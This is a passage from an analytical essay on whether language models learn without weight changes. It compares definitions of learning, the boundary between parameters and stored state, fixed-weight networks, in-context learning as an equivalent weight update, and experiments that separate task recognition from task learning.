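| A developer fine-tunes the model and restores the old weights an hour later | Yes | Yes | One hour |
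| A person holds a phone number in mind while dialling | Yes | Depends on what counts as a parameter in a brain | Usually under a minute |

The three demands are not enough to define learning. The scrambled weights satisfy all of them if nobody repairs the file, but hardly anyone would say that the model had learned from the fault. A definition also needs a condition on the cause of the change. Every definition in the next table has one, whether the cause is experience, a regularity, information from the environment or the optimisation of parameters to reflect data.

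| Case | Mitchell (performance) | De Houwer (behaviour) | Domjan (lasting internal change) | Lövdén (internal change) | ISO/IEC (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in context | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Note in a file | Yes | Yes, once behaviour changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand edit | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Random damage | No | No | No | No | No |
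| Update reversed after an hour | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Phone number in mind | Yes | Probably | No | Probably | Does not apply |

These verdicts assume that fine-tuning works, that the note reaches the model when it is needed, and that Mitchell's performance measure is correct use of the word or number. They also apply the psychologists' definitions to machines, as Lövdén and colleagues intended but Domjan did not.

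The hand edit is harder to classify than the table suggests. Suppose an engineer wants the model to know what "farduddle" means and changes exactly the right weights. The model then behaves as it would after successful fine-tuning, and the two weight files could even be identical. But the model has not processed any information about the word, so Lövdén's definition excludes the edit. The ISO/IEC definition probably excludes it if the engineer types in the numbers, but may include it if an algorithm calculates them from example sentences. Comparing the weights before and after therefore can't establish that a model has learned, even under a definition that requires a change in parameters, because the definition also covers how the weights changed.

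The definitions disagree most about the note and the reversed update. The ISO/IEC definition says that a model has learned if developers fine-tune it for an hour and then restore its original parameters, but that a product relying on the same note for five years has not. This should trouble anyone who cares about parameters because they expect parameter changes to last. Domjan's definition gives a more natural result, since the note endures and the update may not.

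Remembering a phone number just long enough to dial it is the closest human parallel to adaptation in context. Many people would say they hadn't learned a number they forgot right after dialling it, and this is probably the best intuitive support for requiring a lasting change. But the parallel is weaker for a model that works on one task for days with the same context. It may draw thousands of times on what it read on the first day, and "holding it in mind" no longer seems an obvious description of that.

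Requiring a lasting change may therefore rule out learning in a brief conversation, but it doesn't rule out learning by a deployed product that keeps notes. Someone who claims that such a product never learns while its weights are frozen must either require the change to be in the parameters or exclude the notes from the system.

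## Whether parameters can be told apart from other stored state

A definition of learning that requires a change in parameters needs a way to tell parameters from everything else a system stores. But the same stored numbers can be parameters under one description of a program and state under another. This is easy to overlook in a deployed language model, because the weights are in one file and the context is somewhere else.

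### Two descriptions of a coin predictor

Suppose a program predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. It keeps one count for heads and one for tails, both starting at 1, and estimates the chance of heads as the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails.

| Flips so far | Counts (heads, tails) | Estimated chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
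| Heads | (2, 1) | 2/3 |
| Heads, heads | (3, 1) | 3/4 |
| Heads, heads, tails | (3, 2) | 3/5 |

One can describe this program as a predictor with two parameters and a rule for adjusting them. It even fits the ISO/IEC definition of machine learning as optimising parameters, because if the starting counts stand for one imagined head and one imagined tail, each estimate is the value that makes all the real and imagined flips so far most probable.

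One can also describe it as a fixed program that takes in the counts and the latest flip and puts out new counts and a new estimate. Nobody changes the code between flips, so the counts are state, like a language model's key-value cache. Under the parameter definition, whether the program learns therefore depends on how one describes it.

Another programmer might store the flips themselves, as the text "HHT", and have the program recount them before every prediction. Nothing in this version looks like a parameter, but it makes exactly the same predictions. It works much like a frozen language model that reads its whole context.

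Nearest-neighbour methods, a standard part of machine learning courses, also learn by storing examples. To label a new photo, for example, the program finds the most similar photo in its collection and copies that photo's label. Training adds labelled photos to the collection and does not optimise any parameters.

Attention is a close relative of these methods. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, point out that the standard form of attention matches an older statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages stored values and gives more weight to those whose keys resemble the query:

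output = Σ s(k_i, q) v_i / Σ s(k_i, q)

Here q is the query, k_i and v_i are the stored keys and values, and s measures similarity. If storing labelled photos is learning, it seems that storing keys and values could be too, at least while the cache lasts.

### Networks built to learn with fixed weights

Some researchers have designed neural networks that learn without changing their weights. These networks are recurrent, which means they feed some of their signals back to themselves, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that such networks can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any change in its connection weights.

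In ordinary training, each step computes new weights from the old weights, an example and an error. That computation is a function, so a large enough network can approximate it. The network receives the old "weights" as input signals and outputs the new ones as signals that loop back for the next step. Cotter and Conwell (1993), in *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks*, use the first half of this method, supplying variable weights to a network as inputs. In Younger, Conwell and Cotter's *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (1999), the fixed weights encode a learning algorithm and the looping signals store what the network learns.

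Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, had a practical reason to want a network that learns without changing its weights. In their hardware, laser beams carry the signals through a screen whose shades of grey serve as the weights. Changing the screen takes milliseconds, while signals take nanoseconds, so a network that learns through changes in its signals can learn much faster. It could even use weights printed on 35 mm film.

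BooLean, one of Younger and Redd's networks, has 33 neurons and 56 connections. Its fixed weights encode backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how each weight should change. They built networks like this by training or designing small networks for parts of the algorithm and joining them by hand. BooLean receives two true-or-false inputs, along with feedback on its errors, and can learn any of 14 logical functions, such as AND or NOR. On a test bench that did the multiplications with light and the rest in software, learning took 15 steps in one run and 21 in another with the same signal precision, and 75 with finer signals. Younger and Redd report that their networks learned about as fast as ordinary backpropagation with changing weights.

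Nobody has to design the learning algorithm by hand. Yamauchi and Beer (1994), in *Sequential Behavior and Learning in Evolved Dynamical Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve networks that learned from reinforcement which of several sequences to produce. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained a recurrent network on many related tasks and gave it the right answer to the previous step as an extra input. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues explain in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016) that, after this training, the network could improve on new tasks with its weights held constant.

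Wang and colleagues extended the method to learning from rewards. In each episode of their simplest experiment, a network chose 100 times between two slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Its inputs were its last choice, the reward from that choice and the trial number. The researchers trained it on 20,000 episodes, with new payout chances in each. They then froze the weights and tested it on 300 new episodes, resetting its state at the start of each.

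The frozen network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known algorithms for this problem, but higher regret than Gittins indices, the optimal method. Without the reward input, it did no better than chance. The researchers used half of the test episodes to choose the best 5 of 100 training settings, and the plotted results average those settings' scores on the other half. Since the weights were frozen, only the network's state could carry information from one choice to the next.

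Such a network can keep producing what it has learned without a constant stream of corrections. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019) pretrained a network on waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20, froze its weights, and then fed it the error between its output and a wave with a new period. After they switched off the error signal, the network went on producing the new wave. During this last phase, they held one of its feedback signals constant at its recent average, so a signal that had behaved like state during learning now behaved like a parameter.

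The label "weight" is no more reliable. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) describes networks with both fixed and "plastic" weights. The plastic weights reset to zero at the start of each episode and change after every trial, by an amount that depends on the activity at both ends of the connection and on a signal the network generates. In one task, a network saw 20 comparisons between neighbouring items in a hidden ranking of eight. The best version then compared non-neighbouring items, excluding the top and bottom ones, with 98.6% accuracy. By the parameter definition, this network presumably learns and Wang and colleagues' network does not, although both lose what they picked up when the episode ends.

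A network also does not necessarily store what it learns in the weights that its designers set aside for learning. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a network with two learnable weights that learns functions of a single true-or-false input. The stable states into which the whole network settles represent the function. The two weights help to determine those states, but they do not each store one of the function's two outputs.

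### When a context acts like a change in weights

Language models have a more direct link between context and weights. In a transformer block, attention passes its result to a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose first layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that a context has the same effect on the block's output as a particular change to W.

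Let x be the token that the model is processing, which they call the query, and let C be the context. Write A(x) for the output of attention without the context and A(C, x) for its output with the context. To get the effect of the context without including it, we need a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides gives

ΔW A(x) = W (A(C, x) − A(x))

One solution is

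ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

Multiplying both sides by A(x) on the right shows that the formula works whenever A(x) is not zero. Since A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|², the denominator cancels and the required product remains. Everything after W then receives the same numbers as it would with the context, so the output is identical. Other matrices also solve the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

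For example, let W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). The context adds (0, 1) to the output of attention, and W maps this to (0, 2). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), so W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (2, 2). Multiplying A(x) by this matrix gives (1, 2), the same as W times A(C, x).

A second query x′ with the same context has A(x′) = (2, 0) and A(C, x′) = (2, 1). The context again adds (0, 1), but |A(x′)|² is 4, and the formula gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). If the model had stored the first update, this layer would produce (2, 4) for the second query instead of the correct (2, 2). No single change to W gives the correct output for both queries.

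The model makes neither change. W has the same entries before, during and after both queries, and Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never carries out the equivalent computation. They also tested whether a single stored change could approximate the context's effect, by fitting one fixed patch to as many as 100 queries with the same context in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. As they used more queries, the patched model's answers to new queries got closer to those of the original model with the context.

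Real transformers also have skip connections, which carry the output of attention around the MLP and add it to the MLP's output. A change to W can't reproduce the part of the context's effect that bypasses the MLP, so the equivalent update must also add A(C, x) − A(x) to a bias, a constant that the block adds to its output. With several layers, each block needs its own pair of changes. Once the first block has been changed, its output is the same as it would be with the context, so the second block gets the right input, and the same reasoning applies to each later block. In a 10-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues found that the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

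The identity is weak evidence about learning because it holds for any prompt, even gibberish, and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues describe the updates from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive updates can be rewritten this way with algebra. Their comparison with real fine-tuning is better evidence. On linear regression, prompting and fine-tuning reduced error in similar ways and their updates pointed in similar directions, though other researchers argue that such equivalences fail in practice.

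The parameter definition is compatible with the identity because it requires the parameters to actually change. The identity shows only that, for any one output, some change in the weights could produce the same effect as the context. It does not show that every change in the weights could be matched by some context.

Linear attention, a simplified variant of attention, is a harder case for the definition. It compares queries and keys without the usual normalisation, so the context's contribution is

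Σ (k_i · q) v_i = S q, where S = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

A model with linear attention can store the matrix S instead of separate keys and values, adding one term for each new token. Unlike Dherin and colleagues' update in the general case, S does not depend on the query, and it multiplies the query as a weight matrix would. Behrouz and colleagues call S both the network's hidden state and its "fast weights". Both names are established, so whether the model changes its parameters as it reads depends on which one is used.

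### Whether relabelling proves too much

A defender of the parameter definition can reply that calling any stored number a parameter would make every program with memory a learner. A turnstile's counter affects the next number it shows, and a text editor's document affects what appears on the screen, so both would count as changing their parameters in use.

The reply is right that the stored state of any program with memory can be relabelled as parameters. But this would make every such program a learner only if a change in parameters were enough for learning, and the case of the scrambled weights showed that it is not. A definition's other conditions can still exclude the turnstile. Calling its counter a parameter does not show that the turnstile does any task better because of experience, whereas the coin predictor typically gets better at predicting a biased coin.

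Whether the text editor learns is less clear because, like the address database, it improves if the task is suitably chosen. Behrouz and colleagues use a distinction from neuropsychology that helps a little. They count any update that an input causes as memory, and reserve "learning" for acquiring memory that is effective and useful. By these definitions, the editor has memory, and whether it learns depends on what that memory is useful for, regardless of whether it is called a parameter.

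Relabelling also works in the opposite direction. If everything that changes counts as state, then by the same reasoning as in the calculator argument, no model has ever learned anything, even in training. Few people would accept this conclusion or the claim that turnstiles learn. To avoid both, a defender of the parameter definition must find a property that distinguishes parameters from other stored state.

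### Speed and capacity

Control engineers have long distinguished parameters from other state by how fast they change. Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark's textbook *Adaptive Control* (1995) treats the parameters of an adaptive system as states that change slowly. For example, a ship's heading can change within a minute, while its response to the rudder changes over hours as the ship burns fuel or takes on cargo. An autopilot can treat the heading as state and the response as a set of parameters to estimate, although both change within one system. *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (Cotter and Conwell, 1991) similarly treats learning algorithms as equivalent to dynamic systems whose equations have fixed coefficients.

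Behrouz and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks. They define a component's frequency as its number of updates per unit of time, where one unit is one update step on one data point, and they sort components into levels by frequency. In a deployed transformer, they assign the MLP weights a frequency of zero and attention an infinite frequency, because attention adapts to the context immediately. Their own design, Hope, adds MLP blocks that update at various rates between these extremes.

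Behrouz and colleagues conclude that there is no clear border between training and use, and that pretraining is itself in-context learning with the whole training set as the context. This does not mean that current models learn continuously in any strong sense. Nothing in the context ever reaches their slow weights, so Behrouz and colleagues compare them to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new long-term memories.

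Speed of change separates weights from context well in an ordinary frozen transformer, but only because its designers included nothing that changes at an intermediate speed. The network in Miconi's *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2023) has three stores. Evolution changes its innate weights between generations, its plastic weights change over a "lifetime" of 400 trials, and its activations hold information within a single trial. A distinction based on speed could group the plastic weights with either the innate weights or the activations.

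It is also unclear what should count as slow. The key-value cache grows with every token, but in a standard language model each entry stays the same once written, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In a long conversation, the first token's key may therefore stay fixed for days, longer than the weights of a model that a developer fine-tunes every night.

Capacity might also distinguish parameters from other stored state. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) note in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* that a simple recurrent network with N neurons has about N state values and about N² weights. They think this imbalance is a weakness because a network with so many fixed weights and so little room for new information tends to memorise solutions to its training tasks.

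Kirsch and Schmidhuber's own design reverses the proportions of parameters and state. They replaced each weight of a network with a tiny recurrent network whose state serves as the weight, and all the tiny networks share the same parameters. In their experiments, about 2,400 parameters controlled about 257,200 state values. They trained the parameters so that the states carried out backpropagation on pictures of handwritten digits. With the parameters then fixed, a version with no hidden layer learned to classify digits with 90% accuracy. It also learned a new task, classifying pictures of clothing, with 80% accuracy. Ordinary gradient descent did better. They describe the design as "blurring the distinction between a weight and an activation".

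Capacity does not firmly separate parameters from other stored state in language models either. GPT-3's cache is far smaller than its weights even at its maximum context, but in a model of the same shape, the cache would hold as many numbers as the weights at about 74,000 tokens. It would be strange to count the cache as parameters only from that point on.

### Access and reach

For someone worried about a deployed model, it may matter more who can change a store and which later inputs the change affects. Usually only the developer can change the weights, and a change to them can affect every conversation. Any user can add text to the context, but it affects only that user's conversation. Both properties depend on how someone has set up the product, though, as these cases show:

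| Store | How often it changes | Who can cause a change | Where the change has effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Never while frozen | Nobody, until the developer resumes training | Nowhere |
| Weights fine-tuned nightly on user feedback | Daily | Users, through their feedback | Potentially every conversation |
| Weights fine-tuned for one customer | Rarely | The developer | That customer's conversations |
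| AutoHebb's plastic weights | After each trial | The network, from feedback | The rest of the episode |
| Key-value cache | With each token | Anyone who adds text, and the model itself | The rest of the conversation |
| System prompt (instructions placed at the start of every conversation) | When the developer rewrites it | The developer | Every new conversation |
| Shared memory store | When the product saves a note | Users, through the product | Every conversation that loads the note |

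If parameters are whatever only the developer can change, the system prompt is a parameter, and weights that change in response to user feedback are not. If parameters are whatever affects all later conversations, the system prompt is still a parameter, but weights used for only one customer are not. Few people who use the parameter definition would accept these results.

A change to the weights doesn't necessarily affect every input, either. In the worked example, if an engineer added the first ΔW to the stored matrix, the layer would still turn an input of (0, 1) into (0, 2). Dherin and colleagues prove more generally that their update has no effect on inputs at right angles to A(x). A note that the product loads into every conversation could easily change more answers than such an edit would.

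A developer can still define "parameters" as the numbers in a particular file. This definition is precise and easy to check. But an unchanged file doesn't guarantee that changes in the rest of the product are brief, small, under the developer's control or confined to one conversation. Someone who relies on any of these properties has to check for it directly.

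## Whether examples in a prompt teach a task or only identify it

Someone who does not think learning requires a change in parameters can still deny that a frozen model learns from its prompt. On this view, training put every skill into the weights, and examples in the prompt only identify which skill to use. Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. A model trained on millions of reviews can probably already tell positive ones from negative ones, so it may need the examples only to identify the task.

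A model may use the examples in a prompt to identify a task it could already do, which is called task recognition, or to acquire an input-output rule it could not already apply, which is called task learning. Writers often use "learning" without specifying which they mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, discusses in-context learning under the heading "Learning, not Training", but adds that it works when the model already contains enough knowledge to generalise from the examples.

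In some cases, the model may even have seen the test data in training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples in a prompt bring out memorised training data, and that the inputs without their labels are the part most effective at doing so. When examples improved performance, memorisation was also high. Memorised answers may not have caused the improvement, since a familiar dataset could be both easier to remember and easier to get right. Memorisation also can't explain how GPT-3 used "farduddle", a word the experimenters had made up.

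### Choosing among known tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues give a mathematical account of task recognition. They assume that each training document has a hidden "concept" that determines which words tend to follow which. In short biographies, for example, a nationality often follows the name. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can use the same ability to infer that a nationality should come next.

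If we call each concept a task, the model's prediction is an average over tasks:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The second factor is the probability of each task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this is the task's prior probability times the probability of the examples under that task, scaled so that the probabilities of all tasks add up to one.

Suppose there are two kinds of document, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The word after "was" is a nationality 20% of the time in the first kind and 80% of the time in the second. The prompt then gives three people's nationalities, each after "was". Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of three nationalities gives 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072 for the first kind and 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512 for the second. The probability of the second kind is therefore 0.0512 / 0.0584, or about 0.88.

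| Examples so far | Probability of the second kind | Probability that the next word is a nationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Each value in the last column is an average of 0.2 and 0.8, weighted by how probable each kind of document is. The model had both numbers before it saw any examples, and the examples changed only how much each counts.

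Xie and colleagues prove that, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, the model's error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows. The proof allows for prompts that look unlike training text, where few biographies jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. But it assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of the concepts underlying that text.

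Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose as they put more examples in the prompt. But in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, so these models could recognise tasks but not learn them. They suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts if it picked up general operations, such as copying and reordering, that it could combine in new ways.

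Real language models may not follow this account exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, a learner can't expect its prediction to move in a particular direction. In the worked example, the first prediction is 0.26. It rises to 0.385 if the next word is a nationality and falls to 0.216 if not. Weighted by the probabilities of these two outcomes, 0.26 and 0.74, the new predictions average 0.26. A model that violates this property is not doing exact Bayesian inference, though it could still be choosing among known tasks in a less exact way.

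### Whether choosing counts as learning

A doctor who diagnoses a patient with malaria learns what is wrong with this patient, even though she already knew about the disease. Similarly, a model that goes from 0.10 to 0.88 has identified which kind of document it is probably processing. Mitchell's definition counts this as learning if the model's predictions improve as a result, whether or not the model already had the rule it uses. The PAC framework of Wies and colleagues also allows for learning by selection.

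Philosophers have long discussed a related contrast between learning a concept and having it triggered. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, and that they can test only hypotheses they can already represent. He inferred that basic concepts must be innate, and held that experience triggers them. A trigger causes a change without being evidence for anything, roughly as the first moving thing a duckling sees causes the duckling to follow it.

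In Xie and colleagues' account, the examples serve as evidence, since each nationality in the prompt makes it more probable that the document is of a kind that contains many nationalities. This is closer to what Fodor meant by learning than to triggering. A sceptic could reply that the model learns *which* task to do, not *how* to do it. But if Fodor is right, people also choose among hypotheses they could already represent, so the reply would not distinguish people from models. Many philosophers reject his conclusion, but to draw that distinction they would need to explain how people get beyond the hypotheses they could already represent and why a model can't.

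### Experiments with altered labels

Researchers can try to separate recognition from learning by tampering with the labels in a prompt. Suppose the examples are film reviews and the new review is clearly favourable. A model that only recognises the task should answer differently from one that follows the examples:

| Labels in the prompt | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from following the examples |
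|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Positive" | "Positive" |
| Random | "Positive" | No consistent answer |
| Flipped | "Positive" | "Negative" |
| Symbols (0 for negative, 1 for positive) | A guess | 1 |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the examples in prompts random labels. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. They report results for 12 models because they used each one in two ways, predicting the label from the input or the input from the label. They used 26 datasets but tested the two largest models on only six of them.

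Random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. But on one dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, by nearly 14 points.

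Min and colleagues say that whether their models learn when in use depends on the definition of learning. If learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the examples, they think their results suggest that the models do not learn new tasks. If it includes adapting to the format and to the kinds of inputs and labels, the models do learn, because this adaptation made their predictions more accurate.

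Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared prompts whose examples had random labels with prompts whose examples had symbols as labels. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of several sizes on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy varied little with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples.

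When the labels were arbitrary symbols, by contrast, small models did poorly however many examples they got, while large models improved steeply as they got more. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues mostly tested models with no more than 13 billion parameters, so they may have missed an ability that appears mainly in larger ones.

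Also in 2023, Wei and colleagues tested models on examples with flipped labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Small models tended to keep using the labels' usual meanings, whereas large models could follow the examples instead. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) describes the same pattern for labels unrelated to the task, which only large models could use. According to Pan and colleagues, Wei's team also found that instruction tuning strengthened a model's reliance on the usual meanings more than it improved task learning.

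A model that learns to write 1 for favourable reviews has learned a new name for a distinction it could already make. Pan and colleagues concede that models may map the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced kind of task recognition. In *Pelican Soup Framework*, Chiang and Yogatama (2026) theorise that pretraining makes irrelevant labels usable partly through associations between references and their meanings. Still, "farduddle" was also a new name for something familiar, and we would normally say that a child who picks up such a word has learned it.

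### Rules that were not in the training data

Another approach is to control the training data completely. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sequences of numbers, each giving inputs and outputs of one randomly chosen function. After training on linear functions, a frozen model could predict the outputs of new linear functions from examples about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function to data. Other models learned to predict the outputs of new decision trees and small neural networks from examples.

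It is very unlikely that a random linear function in the test had also appeared in training, so the models were not recalling it. Statisticians normally say that a method learns a rule when it uses examples to pick one out of a large enough family. Least squares does this with linear functions, and every PAC learner with a fixed class of rules does it with that class. A sceptic who says that training taught the models the whole family of linear functions, and that the examples only identify a member, is therefore still describing learning in this sense.

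Formal languages make a harder test. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a limited number of states. The strings it accepts form a language. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues randomly generated automata, gave models strings from each automaton's language, and had them produce more strings from it. A randomly generated language may never have been written down before, so this task is closer to the invented code than to the film reviews.

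Later work on pretrained models has moved away from choosing between the two explanations. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the context and that models can learn truly novel tasks from examples, but have difficulty fully overcoming preferences acquired in pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse where they compete more. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) presents a theory that covers errors both in selecting a task and in generalising from the examples. Niu et al., in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

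*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) took the internal representation of a task that a model had formed while processing its context and transferred it to a run on a prompt without examples or instructions. The model could then do the task. This suggests that, at least for simple tasks, the examples had produced an internal state that encoded the task. For tasks with several steps, the representation was more spread out.

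### De Wynter's formal argument

The paper that addresses the question most directly is *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), which appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. The paper argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, then tests how well it works.

De Wynter argues that the PAC condition does not limit how a learner learns, so it can apply to a frozen model together with its prompt, as in the framework of Wies and colleagues. De Wynter emphasises that experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model meets the condition.

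De Wynter's condition is stricter than the usual one, although the paper presents it as a rewording. The error must stay low on new inputs from *every* distribution Q, not only the one that produced the examples. If the learner gets even one possible input wrong, its error will be close to 100% under a Q where that input appears nearly all the time. Strictly, then, only a learner that makes no mistakes can meet the condition. De Wynter's experiments use a less strict test, measuring how quickly accuracy falls under a few particular changes of distribution.

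The formal argument also predicts that instructions should matter less as examples accumulate. If each example is about as informative as the instructions, a prompt with a hundred examples contributes a hundred factors to the probability of an answer, in addition to the single factor from the instructions. In the worked example above, evidence outweighed a prior of 0.9 in the same way.

### What de Wynter's experiments found

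De Wynter tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and Phi-3.5 MoE Instruct) on nine artificial tasks, eight of which had yes-or-no answers. The data contained as little natural language as possible so that the models would have to infer the pattern from the prompt. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. None of the four is a reasoning model, trained to write out long chains of steps before answering, and all are now well behind the best models.

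Prompts had up to 100 examples. Some contained only examples, while others added a description of the task, the formal rules behind it, instructions the model had optimised, or worked reasoning. To guard against memorised answers, De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of items, so a model that had learned the true rule should score about 95%.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average is for the prompt that did best across models, and it excludes at least one model on Reversal, Stack and Hamiltonian because of failures with long prompts. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of three simple methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network).

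| Task | Average of the models | Best single model | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: does a string have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Pattern Matching: does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Reversal: is one half the reverse of the other? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Stack: do these operations give this result? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Vending Machine: is this final balance right? | 81 | 94 | 84 |
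| Hamiltonian: does this path visit every point of a graph once? | 89 | 93 | Not tested |
| Maze Complete: do these moves join two parts of a path? | 77 | 83 | Not tested |
| Maze Solve: do these moves lead to the exit? | 63 | 70 | Not tested |
| Vending Machine: what is the final balance? | 16 | 20 | Not tested |

The simple methods beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried them, but they beat the best single model only on Parity. They were trained on 2,000 labelled items, twenty times as many as the longest prompt contained, while the language models had a great deal of pretraining. Neither side had a clear advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that in-context learning is worse at getting information out of examples.

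Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and the differences between models and between prompts shrank. The best averages mostly came at 50 or 100 examples. But tasks that look formally similar had very different results. A finite automaton can solve both Pattern Matching and Maze Solve, yet their averages are 31 points apart.

De Wynter then changed the test inputs to make them less and less like the examples. Accuracy fell more than three times as steeply with worked reasoning as with examples alone. De Wynter takes this as a sign that models rely too heavily on incidental features of the examples. Another possible reason is that many of the changed inputs were longer. In Reversal, where accuracy fell most, the average length went from 86 to 567 characters, and even a person who knows how to check a reversed string will make more mistakes on a longer one.

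Several further experiments varied the prompt:

- **Nonsense instructions.** De Wynter replaced the description of the task with random words. With 100 examples, the average on Parity was 80%, the same as with the best ordinary prompt, but on Stack it was only 56%, compared with 73%.
- **Nonsense reasoning.** When the worked reasoning in the examples was also random, average accuracy fell to 23%, mostly because the models stopped giving usable answers. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless reached 76% on Stack.
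- **Order and choice of examples.** Shuffling the same examples made little difference. Drawing new ones for each question lowered GPT-4o's average from 48% to 43%.
- **One label only.** GPT-4o did about as well when every example had the same label.
- **No pretraining.** A small Qwen 2 model with random weights scored zero on all five tasks that de Wynter gave it. Its trained version got 73.5% on Pattern Matching with 20 examples.

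The result for examples with only one label is hard to explain if examples teach the rule, because such examples give the model no contrast between right and wrong cases. De Wynter's test with random labels is less informative than it sounds, because it also randomised the labels of the test items. No method could therefore have done better than chance, and the test doesn't repeat Min and colleagues' experiment.

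Many errors were also in the format of the answer rather than the judgement. De Wynter counts these as incorrect, which is why some averages are below the 50% that guessing would give. Excluding them raises the average for prompts with only examples from 43% to 53%. That is still not much better than guessing, but the average covers every task and every number of examples, including prompts with just two.

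De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but a relatively weak form with limited ability to generalise across tasks. De Wynter also conjectures that reasoning models would do better on these tests but would still have trouble with complex tasks and unfamiliar inputs. Formal tasks suit this kind of follow-up because researchers can work out how hard each problem should be and compare that with how models perform, as Petty et al. (2026) point out in proposing their own test.

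### Weak learning and no learning

In-context learning can be limited and still be learning. A student who can do long division but makes mistakes with large numbers has learned long division, though not very well. A definition could exclude weak learning only by setting a minimum standard, and Mitchell's sets none. If examples raise a model's accuracy on a task, the model has learned to that extent, whether it acquired a new rule or found one it already had. De Wynter's results mostly support this conclusion, as do Min and colleagues' results with random labels.

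De Houwer and colleagues' definition leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. A prompt with random labels still contains regularities, such as one of two words following each of sixteen reviews, and these change how the model responds. The experiments with altered labels show which regularities have an effect. The pairing of inputs with labels seems to matter little in small models but can matter a great deal in large ones.

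The transplanted task representations are good evidence for the kind of internal change that Lövdén and colleagues require, but none of these experiments tested whether the change lasts.

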